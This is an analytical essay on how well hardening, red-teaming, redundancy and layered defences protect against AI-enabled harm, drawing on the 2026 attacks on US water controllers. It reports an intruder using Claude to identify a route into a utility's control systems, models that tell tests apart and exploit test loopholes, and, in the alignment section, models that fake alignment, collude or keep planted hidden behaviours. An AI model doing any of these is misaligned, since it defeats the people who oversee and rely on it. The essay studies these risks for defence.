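# Hardening, red-teaming and redundancy as defences against AI-enabled harm: what they cover and what they miss

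## What are hardening, red-teaming and redundancy, and what are they meant to stop?

Hardening, red-teaming and redundancy are three long-established ways of protecting a system that people depend on. Hardening means changing the system to make it more difficult to break into or damage. Red-teaming means attacking one's own system, or having someone else attack it, to find its weaknesses. Redundancy means having more than one way to perform a function, so that one failure does not stop it. The operator, meaning the organisation that runs the system (such as a utility, a hospital or an AI developer), chooses among them.

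Hardening, red-teaming and redundancy are all older than modern AI and mostly guard against things that have nothing to do with it, but AI has given operators new reasons to care about them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes criminals and state-associated groups using AI tools in cyber operations. It also describes several developers adding safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

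### An attack on a water plant

On the morning of 27 July 2026, officials in Braham, a small city in Minnesota, announced that the municipal water plant was offline for unknown reasons. A cyberattack had shut down the plant's operating controls, and with them the well and the treatment works, according to CBS News' *Cyberattack briefly shuts down Braham water plant*. Public works crews found the cause and dealt with it, and the plant was running again just under two hours after the announcement. The water stayed safe and there was no physical damage.

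The attack on Braham was almost certainly one of a larger set. Hackers tried to break into at least 30 municipal water systems in Minnesota over two days, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *How Hackers Attack Municipal Water Systems*. Across the country, they targeted more than 100 internet-exposed systems in the water sector in July 2026, according to a federal count reported in TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*.

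The attackers targeted programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run pumps, valves and alarms, rather than the utilities' office computers. Homeland Security News Wire compares such a controller to a household thermostat, which reads the temperature and switches the heating on or off. These controllers are a form of operational technology, meaning computers that control physical equipment. Water treatment is physical engineering and chemistry and does not need an internet connection, but utilities connect their equipment to save labour. The superintendent of the treatment plant in Concord, New Hampshire, said in New Hampshire Bulletin's *Cyber threats an immense and global challenge for NH's water suppliers* (2026) that remote and automated operation lets the plant run with less than half the staff it would need offline.

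Braham's announcement did not describe the method. Three days later, the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) described a pattern of attacks across at least seven states in *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). The attackers reached controllers connected directly to the internet, changed the controllers' network addresses and set new passwords. Staff could then no longer monitor the equipment or, in some cases, control it.

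Before such an attack begins, hardening and red-teaming can help, but redundancy cannot. Hardening is mostly dull work. The operator takes the controller off the public internet, routes any remote access through a guarded gateway, sets a strong password and lets the controller accept commands only from a short list of machines. A red team would approach the utility from outside, as the attackers did, and its most useful finding might be a forgotten connection. CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, warned that the attackers were also reaching cellular modems that staff, vendors or contractors had installed and that routine scans may miss. Even a utility with mature security cannot harden a modem it does not know about.

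If the intruder reaches a controller that has a key switch, the switch can still protect the program. The FBI and EPA advise leaving it in the "run" position, which blocks changes to the program. A remote intruder cannot turn a physical key, so the switch is a hard barrier, a defence that rules out a kind of attack, whereas a password only makes the attack slow or tedious. Segmentation also helps. It divides a network so that a break-in to one part does not open the rest, which keeps an intruder in one pumping station from reaching the next. A red team can test whether anyone would notice the intrusion, which is not guaranteed. At least one organisation reported altered controller programs after its staff spotted discrepancies across several sites.

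Once the pumps stop responding, the utility depends on redundancy. Crews drive out and work the equipment by hand, standby systems take over, and engineers reload the controller from a clean copy of its program. The FBI and EPA found that how badly a utility suffered in July depended partly on whether it could switch to manual operation. Some fared worse than Braham, with flooding, loss of pressure, boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. But a backup may contain the intruder's changes, so someone has to check it before loading it. And a plant that runs on half the staff because of automation has fewer people to send to the valves.

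After the attack, Braham's city administrator asked for a new review of the city's study of its own vulnerabilities in light of what the attack had exposed. In effect, the city treated the attack like a red-team exercise.

As far as the federal notices show, none of this required a flaw in the controllers' software, but many other attacks do require one. A flaw is a mistake in software that an attacker can use, and a patch is a software change that removes it. A patch protects only the machines on which somebody has installed it. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know of, so no patch for it exists. Once a manufacturer ends support for an old device, the owner can replace or isolate it but cannot expect further patches. Attackers routinely look for these unsupported devices.

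### Layers with holes in them

Any of these measures can fail, so defenders usually combine several. This approach is called defence in depth, and each layer is there to stop what the others let through. Nuclear engineers made it an organising principle, and *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) takes its definition from the US nuclear regulator, which asks for multiple independent layers so that "no single layer, no matter how robust, is exclusively relied upon". The regulator's examples include access controls, physical barriers, duplicated safety functions and emergency response. Hardening and redundancy both supply such layers. Red-teaming shows the operator where the layers are weak, but does not itself stop an attack.

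Most people picture these defences as a stack of Swiss cheese. The image comes from James Reason, a psychologist who studied everyday slips. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces how it took shape. In a pub in 1987, the nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew overlapping planes on a napkin, and Reason added holes. Rob Lee, who headed Australia's air safety investigation bureau, suggested the cheese in the early 1990s. A 1995 book on aviation maintenance made some use of it, and Reason then introduced it to doctors in the *British Medical Journal*.

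*Human error* (Reason, 2000) compares each defensive layer to a slice of Swiss cheese. Some layers are engineered, such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, while others rely on people, such as pilots and surgeons, or on procedures. Every layer has holes that keep opening and closing, and harm gets through only when the holes in all the layers line up.

In the Swiss cheese model, hardening closes holes, redundancy adds slices, and a red team looks for holes that line up through the whole stack. People seem to find closing holes the more natural idea. In *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, Perneger (2005) showed the model to health professionals who already used it. According to Larouzee and Le Coze, most of them said that fixing a hole would make the system safer, but few chose adding a barrier, which is what a slice represents.

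The safety researcher Nancy Leveson objects that this picture assumes the barriers are independent of one another and that there is some randomness in whether the holes line up. Larouzee and Le Coze reply, with some justice, that Reason never offered it as a scientific model and that its value lies in giving people of different trades something to reason with. Leveson's point still matters for anyone who wants to rely on layers, as a near-disaster from 1961 illustrates. A B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation sequence. That bomb had four safety mechanisms. Ee and colleagues report that the fall disengaged one and the break-up of the aircraft defeated two more, which left a single low-voltage switch. One accident had removed three of the four layers, although one could count it as a success for defence in depth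 because the last layer held. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause disables several layers or spares at once. How much protection an extra layer gives depends heavily on whether it would fail along with the others.

### Resist, absorb, recover, adapt

Defence in depth describes how to arrange protections, but not what each should do or when. Bengio and colleagues address this with a scheme based on resilience, which they define as the ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks and harms. The table gives their examples of these four functions for AI-enabled cyberattack. The last column, which shows where the three defences fit, is an addition to their scheme.

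| Function | What it does | Examples against cyberattack | Where the three defences fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resist | Makes a shock less likely or less severe before it comes | Requiring more than one proof of identity at login; regular assessments to find and patch weaknesses | Hardening, guided by red-teaming |
| Absorb | Keeps critical functions going during the shock | Segmentation and automatic shutdown to isolate infected systems, while backup infrastructure carries on | Redundancy, together with hardening done in advance |
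| Recover | Restores normal function | Rebuilding systems from offline backups, without paying a ransom | Redundancy |
| Adapt | Leaves society less vulnerable to the next shock | Incentives to adopt security measures; reporting incidents to qualified bodies | Red-teaming, and the hardening that follows from it |

The fit is imperfect in places. Segmentation is a form of hardening, but it helps mostly after an intruder has got in. The examples under "adapt" mostly concern law, money and reporting, which an engineer at a single utility cannot supply. The scheme is also about protecting society, while a backup inside one organisation may depend on something outside it. After Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights stayed delayed because road and rail problems kept airline staff from getting to work.

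Bengio and colleagues drew their examples from harms that did not involve AI, and they found little evidence on how well most such measures work when AI is involved. The scheme is best used as a checklist for finding gaps. For example, a utility that has spent its whole budget on resistance and never practised running its pumps by hand can use the table to see what it lacks.

### Accidents, assisted attackers and capable adversaries

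How well a set of layers works depends on what it faces, and three sources of harm need separate treatment.

Accidents happen without anyone intending them. Parts wear out, a tired technician opens the wrong valve, or an aircraft breaks up. The Swiss cheese model suits such cases because, as Perneger observes, it emphasises randomness rather than deliberate action. If the holes in the layers open and close by chance, they will seldom line up, so a few mediocre layers can together provide decent protection.

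A more recent concern is the attacker with limited skill who gets help from AI. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown intruder used two commercial AI products, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, to compromise several Mexican government organisations, including the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey. The industrial security company Dragos examined more than 350 files from the operation, most of them attack scripts written by AI. Its report, *AI in the Breach*, found no sign that the intruder knew much about operational technology or had set out to attack it. Claude supplied that knowledge, and within hours of the intruder gaining access to the office network, it had identified a gateway towards the utility's control systems and rated it a valuable target. The attempt to log in to the gateway failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the intruder reached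 the control systems.

The attacker built tools in hours that would once have taken days or weeks, but the techniques were familiar, so ordinary hardening is still valuable against this kind of attacker. At Monterrey it appears to have held at the most important boundary, though the attacker compromised the office network. Dragos concludes that prevention alone will become less effective and that utilities also need to watch their control networks for intruders. The company sells that kind of monitoring, which calls for some caution, but the conclusion fits the facts of the case.

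A capable adversary studies the defences, adapts to them and can keep trying. States are the familiar example. US agencies assess that a group affiliated with Iran has attacked controllers in water, energy and local government to cause disruption, according to the joint advisory *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026). New Hampshire Bulletin reported that the US government has tentatively attributed the July attacks to Iran too. If so, a state used a rather crude method, presumably because it was enough. An adversary's capability depends on what it can do once the crude method fails, which a single incident may not reveal.

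An AI system acting on its own, against the wishes of the people responsible for it, would belong in the same category if it were capable enough. Dragos had not seen autonomous AI compromise and disrupt industrial systems when it published its Monterrey findings in 2026. But Bengio and colleagues note that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, which is a modest form of studying the defences. The Swiss cheese picture is much less reassuring against any adversary of this kind, state or AI, because the adversary searches for places where the holes line up instead of relying on chance.

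Nothing that happened in July came close to a catastrophe. From here on, catastrophic harm means deaths in the thousands or more, or the loss of an essential service across a large region for weeks or longer. This threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but it clearly includes an engineered pandemic and excludes a town losing its water plant for a morning. Whether attacks on infrastructure become catastrophic depends largely on how many small failures happen at once. The United States has about 152,000 public drinking water systems, and an attacker who must work out each one separately will not get far. However, the FBI and EPA noticed that several of the July victims had similar network set-ups from outside contractors, which could let an attacker repeat one success many times. If one contractor gave fifty towns the same weak set-up, they could all lose their controls on the same morning and then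 seek help from the same state office.

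## Why defend the world around AI as well as the AI itself?

The measures that would have helped Braham all change a water plant, not an AI model. Most work on the risks of advanced AI focuses on the model instead. Developers train it to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, or limit who may use it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues in detail for working on both the model and the world around it. The paper calls measures that shape a model or its release "capability-modifying". It uses "adaptation" for measures that reduce the expected harm from AI, taking as given what AI can do and how widely it has spread.

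Climate policy similarly includes both cutting emissions and adapting to the effects of warming, for example by building sea walls. Bernardi and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that about 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation. They think efforts to manage the risks of advanced AI now focus too much on the AI itself and too little on adaptation.

### Why control of the models weakens

As the price of a given AI capability falls, more people can afford to build it, whatever the leading developers decide. Training GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, cost at least $4.6 million in computing, by one estimate. Two years later, the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than was used to train GPT-3.

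A regulator who sets limits at a fixed level of capability must therefore oversee ever smaller companies, and perhaps one day private individuals. Bernardi and colleagues consider this impractical and undesirable. Overseeing only the few developers at the frontier is more manageable, but capabilities that were at the frontier a few years ago then spread with little supervision.

Safeguards on AI models have gaps. Some developers release models without them, some users remove or evade them, and models can leak. Meta's Llama appeared online a week after Meta offered it to researchers on request. Even a safeguard that works can block legitimate use. A model that refuses to discuss virology may frustrate a student of infectious disease as well as a would-be bioterrorist. Bernardi and colleagues conclude that society needs to adapt to AI as well as control the models.

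Their premise has held up well. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) puts open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. It also warns that developers are distributing models with biological and chemical capabilities above PhD level on some benchmarks, with safeguards that people can consistently bypass.

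### Avoid, defend, remedy

Bernardi and colleagues sort the possible adaptations by where they act in the chain of events that leads to harm. Someone develops a capability, it spreads, and somebody uses it dangerously. If the attempt succeeds, it causes an initial harm, and wider damage may follow. Controls on models act on development and spread. Avoidance makes the dangerous use harder or more costly to attempt, defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage after it succeeds.

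One of the paper's examples is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure. The paper uses a non-state group partly because such a group may fear retaliation less than a government would. The attack would first knock equipment offline or break it, and the wider damage could include deaths or even an international conflict.

Avoidance includes international agreements to track and prosecute such groups, and better detection of intruders. Defence includes AI systems that find and patch flaws, and networks for organisations to warn one another. Remedy includes compensation, backup power for hospitals, and drills for restarting the electricity grid.

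In this scheme, hardening belongs mostly under defence, and redundancy under remedy. Bernardi and colleagues extend red-teaming beyond its usual scale by suggesting that organisations be funded to red-team society as a whole for weaknesses that AI could expose. Avoidance also includes the threat of punishment, which hardening, red-teaming and redundancy don't provide. That threat may do little to deter a terrorist who expects to die, and it is not obvious what it would mean for an AI system acting on its own.

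### Resilience as a central aim

Since 2024, defending the world around AI has moved from a proposed complement to defending the AI itself towards the centre of some people's plans. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to stay widely available. They see alignment, or making models pursue the goals their developers intend, as only one part of a broad set of defences. They also expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on capability, and they believe this gives institutions time to reform. People who expect superintelligence to overcome all such limits tend to regard the question as moot.

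Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) and the American research organisation RAND (2026) both make resilience their overall approach to catastrophic risk. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's paper, argues that drastic policies designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters worse if AI turned out to resemble earlier technologies. Backup power and rehearsed recovery are useful in either case. RAND recommends resilience as the central goal of AI policy while leading experts disagree about how fast AI will progress and how risky it will be. This is probably the most persuasive part of the case, because it does not depend on settling the debate about timelines.

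The Singapore Consensus shows how far the idea has spread among researchers. Its 2025 edition grouped safety research under risk assessment, development and control. In 2026 its contributors, more than 100 people from 13 countries, added societal resilience as a fourth pillar. They said preventing harm was not enough because incidents of misuse and malfunction were growing.

The research goals under the new pillar range from screening orders for synthetic DNA to helping institutions recover from disruption. The contributors want AI systems that specialise in defence, and want developers to share incident reports, much as competing aircraft manufacturers pool accident data. They also think it is especially urgent for governments to prepare for AI-enabled terrorism in the months after the July 2026 report. But the Singapore Consensus is a research agenda, and its contributors do not all agree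 on how to rank its items. It is good evidence that experts think resilience deserves study, but gives much less reason to believe that any particular measure works.

### Speeding up defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, reaches a similar view out of enthusiasm for technology. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) argued that technology's benefits are so large that even a decade's delay would do great harm, but that its direction matters and the pursuit of profit alone will not find the right one. He proposed "d/acc" (decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration), which means speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves more than they help people attack.

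His reasons are partly political. Where attack is easy, he expects either a constant risk of catastrophe or a protector who takes charge permanently. Free societies do better where defence is easy. So, unlike those who would rely on mass surveillance, he favours protection that doesn't require trusting that good people, or good AIs, are in control.

Buterin (2025) illustrates this in *d/acc* with an imagined pandemic in 2042. Buildings already filter their air, and people carry pocket testers that receive a software update for the new virus. Instructions for making a vaccine will follow within weeks. About 60% of people take basic precautions, which together with the filters stop a disease that might have been five times worse than Covid. The numbers are invented, but the example shows the value of defences like air filters, which also protect people who ignore every warning.

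### Will the defences arrive in time?

Buterin thought the most compelling objection to his 2023 essay came from critics concerned with AI safety. They told him that human-level AI might be three years away and superintelligence another three. That would not leave enough time to fit air filters everywhere, they argued, so someone would also have to slow the dangerous work.

Bernardi and colleagues concede part of this. Societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood, and AI may create problems faster than institutions can solve them. Some of the damage might be irreversible. A utility that takes years to adopt AI may also take years to adopt a defence, so the slow pace of organisational change, which Kapoor and colleagues find reassuring, is less reassuring here. Some operators, however, are adopting AI quickly. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and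 Kolasky (2026) warn that AI is entering the core of American infrastructure faster than anyone can guard against its risks.

The usual reply is to start early and gain time. Two US government research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, began investing in work to harden infrastructure before AI tools for finding flaws became widespread. Bernardi and colleagues also recommend staged release, in which a developer makes a new model available gradually so that others can prepare.

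Buterin goes further and would make people legally liable for damage involving AI, including the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over in the process of causing a catastrophe. If that proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. More recently, he backed the Chinese developer Moonshot AI for leaving advanced offensive cyber capabilities out of the training data for its model Kimi 3.1. According to iProUP's *Vitalik Buterin advierte que la IA ultra regulada podría profundizar la desigualdad*, he argued that the world needs all the time it can get to harden itself and check old code.

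These answers are reasonable, but staged release and limits on computing both gain time by controlling models or chips, and the case for adaptation starts from the claim that such control will weaken. Defending the world therefore cannot replace control of the models, at least until the defences are finished.

The time needed depends on the defence. A lag of 3 to 12 months may be long enough for a software company to issue a patch and for diligent customers to install it, but it is far too short to replace the controllers in thousands of water plants. Making equipment owners liable might speed that up, but Buterin proposes this partly to put liability on parties that have money, and a small-town utility often has little to spend on security.

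### Can attackers use the same research?

An AI system that finds software flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker. The Singapore Consensus reports that new models have increased the number of flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Whether this improves security depends on whether defenders or attackers find each flaw first. The Singapore Consensus raises a similar concern about research into supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, because developers could use the results to build systems that humans cannot reliably monitor.

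Buterin proposes choosing tools that are naturally better at protecting than at destroying. This works well for air filters, backup generators and valves that staff can turn by hand, because research on them barely helps an attacker. It works poorly for software that finds flaws, since protecting a system and attacking it can both start with finding the same flaw.

Bernardi and colleagues rely on a head start for that case. If defenders have the best models while most attackers have older or weaker ones, defenders can find and fix flaws before attackers can exploit them. There is some evidence of such a gap. In a joint test that British and American government institutes published in July 2026, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, which measures offensive cyber ability. The leading closed American models averaged 76.2%, iProUP reported. Part of the gap may reflect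 Moonshot's decision to trim K3's offensive capabilities, and other developers might not make the same choice.

The head start is also hard to reconcile with Buterin's wish to spread power. In an essay described in EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), he argues that publicly available models would widen access to defensive tools. That is true, but they would also shorten the head start. Keeping the best models with a few trusted defenders preserves the head start but leaves out most of the world's utilities and hospitals. Nobody seems to have found a good way round this trade-off yet.

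### Does resilience excuse recklessness?

AI developers have less reason to prevent shocks if everyone expects society to absorb them. A developer collects the revenue from its model, while others, such as public works crews, deal with the damage. In *Resilience without limits*, Willy De Backer (2026) raises a related worry about crisis planning in general, arguing that talk of resilience lets a society discuss loss without naming what it will lose.

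The vagueness of the term "AI resilience" makes this easier. More than 50 experts who spoke to the trade publication ITPro could not fully agree on what it means (*AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*). The same article reports that the OpenAI Foundation, which is tied to one of the leading developers, has committed $25 billion to societal resilience. The foundation could be taking responsibility for the effects of AI, or the commitment could draw attention away from how the models are built, and its size does not show which.

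Supporters of resilience mostly reply that they never meant it as a substitute for controls on models. The Singapore Consensus, for example, keeps its three older pillars. It also says that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, and calls for stronger incentives and accountability.

This defends the supporters' intentions, but a careless developer can still use their language. Liability is a better answer, because it can make those who profit from a model pay for harm that others suffered. Buterin would place liability first on the people who use AI, since they decide what it does, but he accepts that companies that build or supply the models are reasonable targets too.

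### Sparse evidence

A more basic difficulty is that there is little evidence on how well these measures work when AI is involved, as the *International AI Safety Report* notes. Bernardi and colleagues offer their examples to prompt thought and make no claims about the merits of any particular measure.

The gap is understandable. AI's role in a harm is often indirect and harder to trace than smoking's role in disease, so it is hard to tell what a defence prevented. The Singapore Consensus points out that resilience improves with practice but that there are few chances to practise. It calls on governments and companies to learn from today's smaller harms before larger ones arrive.

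Bernardi and colleagues suggest testing defences with controlled trials and natural experiments, then expanding, changing or dropping them according to the results. A state could, for example, have half its water utilities rehearse manual operation and compare how the two halves cope with the next outage, whatever its cause. Some defences can be justified before such studies are done. A hospital generator is useful after a storm as well as after a cyberattack, so the hospital has reason to buy one even if AI never causes a blackout. The shortage of evidence matters most for defences meant mainly to counter AI, such as giving selected defenders early access to the strongest models.

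## How much protection does each added layer give?

A hospital with one generator must decide whether a second is worth the money. Operators face a similar choice when they consider adding a pump, a password or a filter on an AI model. How much protection another layer adds depends on how often each layer fails, but often depends more on how likely the layers are to fail together, which is much harder to measure.

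### Layers that fail independently

Suppose that an attack must get past n layers, and that each layer misses it with probability p. The layers fail independently if the failure of one makes the failure of the others no more likely. In that case the second layer misses a fraction p of the attacks that passed the first, the third misses a fraction p of what is left, and so on. The probability P that every layer misses the attack is then

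P = pⁿ

If each layer independently misses one attack in 10, two layers let through one in 100 and three let through one in 1,000. Several mediocre layers can therefore look better than one good one. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare a single safety technique that fails one time in 100 with ten techniques that each fail one time in ten. If the ten fail independently, they all fail together one time in ten billion. But if they all fail under exactly the same conditions, the chance of failure is still one in ten, the same as with just one of them.

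### Causes that layers share

Real layers usually fall somewhere between these extremes. Reliability engineers have a simple way to describe the middle ground, called the beta-factor model. It uses one number, here b, for the share of each layer's failures that come from a cause common to all the layers. The common cause strikes with probability bp and disables everything at once. Each layer also fails for reasons of its own, with probability (1 − b)p, and these failures are independent. Adding the two routes to disaster gives

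P ≈ bp + ((1 − b)p)ⁿ

The result is approximate because it counts twice the rare case in which both happen.

If p is again 0.1 and b is also 0.1, nine in ten of each layer's failures are independent of the other layers. For three layers, the formula gives 0.01 + 0.09³, or about 1.07%, which is more than ten times the 0.1% for fully independent layers. A fourth layer lowers the figure only to about 1.01%. Adding more layers can never bring it below 1%, because the term bp, which is 0.01 here, does not depend on n.

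There are better ways to spend the money. Halving b, by removing half of the shared causes, would lower the three-layer figure to about 0.59%. Adding a fourth layer that also fails one time in ten, but shares no causes with the other three, would lower it to about 0.11%, a far larger improvement than the operator would get from a fourth layer that shares those causes.

The beta-factor model is crude because it assumes that a common cause disables either every layer or none. According to NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for risk analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, American nuclear plants have mostly replaced it in their risk assessments. The regulator's models use records of past failures to estimate how often one event disabled exactly one component in a group, exactly two, and so on. They therefore cover cases where a single cause disables two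 of three pumps. The handbook still allows the beta-factor model when data are scarce or a simpler approach will do. Data on defences against AI-enabled attack are scarce, so the value of 0.1 for b is only an illustration.

### A hundred attempts

Repeated attempts can defeat a defence that stops 99% of attacks. If each attempt succeeds with probability P, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in m attempts is 1 − (1 − P)ᵐ. When P is 1.07%, an attacker has about a 66% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and an even chance after about 65.

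The table gives the attacker's chance of success when p is 0.1, for independent layers and for layers that share a tenth of their failures.

| Layers | One attempt, independent layers | One attempt, b = 0.1 | 100 attempts, independent layers | 100 attempts, b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.81% | 63% | 84% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% | 9.5% | 66% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% | 1.0% | 64% |
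| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.00% | 0.000001% | 63% |

With these numbers, ten layers that share a tenth of their failures protect about as well as two independent ones.

The figures for 100 attempts can overstate the risk. An attacker who repeats the same attack on an unchanged system will often get the same result each time, so 100 attempts may be little more likely to succeed than one. Defenders may also notice the failures and block the attacker before the hundredth try.

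A capable adversary, however, breaks the assumptions, mostly to the defender's disadvantage. Because p is an average over many possible attacks, the adversary can pick one that works better than average. It can also learn from each failure, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. It can avoid a layer altogether, as the attackers on American water systems did when they came in through cellular modems instead of a guarded gateway. It can also look for an attack that defeats several layers for the same reason, which in effect raises b.

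Feedback to the attacker can greatly reduce the protection that layers give. An attacker who must pass three independent layers at once, each with a one-in-ten chance, needs 1,000 attempts on average. If the attacker can tell which layer stopped the last attempt and can reuse whatever worked on the earlier ones, the average falls to about 30, because the ten or so attempts needed for each layer add up instead of multiplying. Operators who rely on the product rule therefore have good reason not to tell intruders exactly what stopped them.

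### Do separate teams make separate mistakes?

Some of the best evidence on whether failures are independent comes from software. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from the same specification without talking to one another. The versions run side by side, and the majority answer is used. Like a stack of protective layers, this relies on failures seldom coinciding, although two wrong versions out of three can defeat the vote, whereas an attack must get past every layer.

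In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They asked 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine to each write a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The researchers used a different set of tests for each version so that the tests would not filter out the same mistakes from all of them.

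Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on one million random test cases and compared the outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 127 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures had been independent. On two tests, eight versions failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, with a test statistic of 100.51 against a threshold of 2.33.

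The students made the shared mistakes independently. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which fails in borderline cases because the computer rounds its numbers. More than one student, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, forgot one of the ways in which they can. Programs from the two universities shared faults, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. About half of all the faults appeared in two or more programs. Apparently some parts of a problem are difficult enough that competent people make mistakes in the same places.

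The experiment's designers acknowledged its limits. It used one problem, no program was longer than 1,004 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The result showed that multiple versions may be less reliable than the product rule predicts, not that they are useless.

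AI systems have since made the experiment much cheaper to repeat. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 combinations of model and language, 48 produced a program that passed the screening. In a million tests, two or more of these programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

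Voting still cut failures substantially, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and about two-thirds of the possible groups never failed. But if the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, groups would have averaged less than one failure. An operator who assumed independence would therefore expect an improvement of several hundredfold and get a threefold one.

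A broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), found much the same. Twelve AI models wrote solutions to 224 programming problems, and the study measured how much a majority vote improved results, as a share of the improvement expected if the versions failed independently. That share barely rose, from 43% with three versions to 44% with five, and it fell below 30% when one model wrote every version. Newer models will make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes that remain may still be shared.

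None of these experiments can certify that a set of layers is independent enough to prevent a catastrophe. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli of NASA argued that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when the required reliability is extremely high. Showing that two layers fail together less than once in a million attempts would take millions of realistic attempts. An operator that quotes a tiny failure probability for a layered defence has almost certainly multiplied the figures for the separate layers instead of measuring the whole.

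### Alignment techniques with the same weaknesses

AI developers increasingly describe their own safety work as defence in depth, so the question of shared failures applies to them too. Dung and Mai examined seven techniques for making AI models behave as intended. They set these against seven conditions, or failure modes, under which a technique might not work:

- The technique costs so much, in money or performance, that developers skip it.
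- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- A model learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' aims.
- AI systems collude with one another.
- Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general.
- Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- A model draws dangerous lessons from its safety training and behaves differently in new situations.

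The next table summarises their judgements.

| Technique | How it works | Where Dung and Mai expect it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's outputs, and training favours the ones they prefer | Capability, pretence, narrow training, judging, new situations |
| AI feedback | An AI does the rating, guided by written principles | The same five, and collusion |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | The same five, and collusion |
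| Debate | Two AI systems argue in front of a human judge | Capability, collusion, narrow training, judging, new situations; cost unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter internal patterns linked to concepts such as honesty | Pretence, new situations |
| Scientist AI | A proposed system explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | Cost; capability and collusion unclear |
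| Iterated amplification | People split difficult tasks into easier ones for AI systems, then train a stronger system on the results | Cost, new situations; pretence and collusion unclear |

The first three techniques fit easily into the way companies already train models, and they share five of the seven failure modes. A developer who adds AI feedback to human feedback may get better results in ordinary use, but should not expect much extra protection if a model is pretending to be aligned. This fits an experiment that Dung and Mai cite, in which three standard training methods used together failed to remove a hidden behaviour that researchers had planted in a model.

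Other combinations look better in theory. Debate and representation engineering share only the problem of new situations, so each could cover most of the other's gaps. But when Dung and Mai wrote, nobody had shown that debate could be built into a leading general-purpose model. The problem of new situations affects every technique in the table except Scientist AI, so it comes closest to being a common cause of failure.

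Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. They ran no tests, they chose the techniques and failure modes themselves, and several of their judgements could reasonably go the other way. They are also not entirely consistent: in their table, iterated amplification is not vulnerable to pretence or collusion, but in the text they write that it may be prone to both. The table's yes-or-no entries can't give a value for b, because two techniques may both be vulnerable to a deceptive model without the same model deceiving both. The comparison also leaves out monitoring and safety testing, which work differently and may fail differently. The analysis is most useful for choosing which combinations to test.

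### What makes layers different

Buying from different makers helps avoid shared failures. In the study by Nogueira and colleagues, the choice of AI models affected the benefit of voting much more than the choice of programming language or instructions did. But two makers may use the same parts, train on the same data or copy the same design. The NRC handbook warns analysts that a different manufacturer does not necessarily mean a different design.

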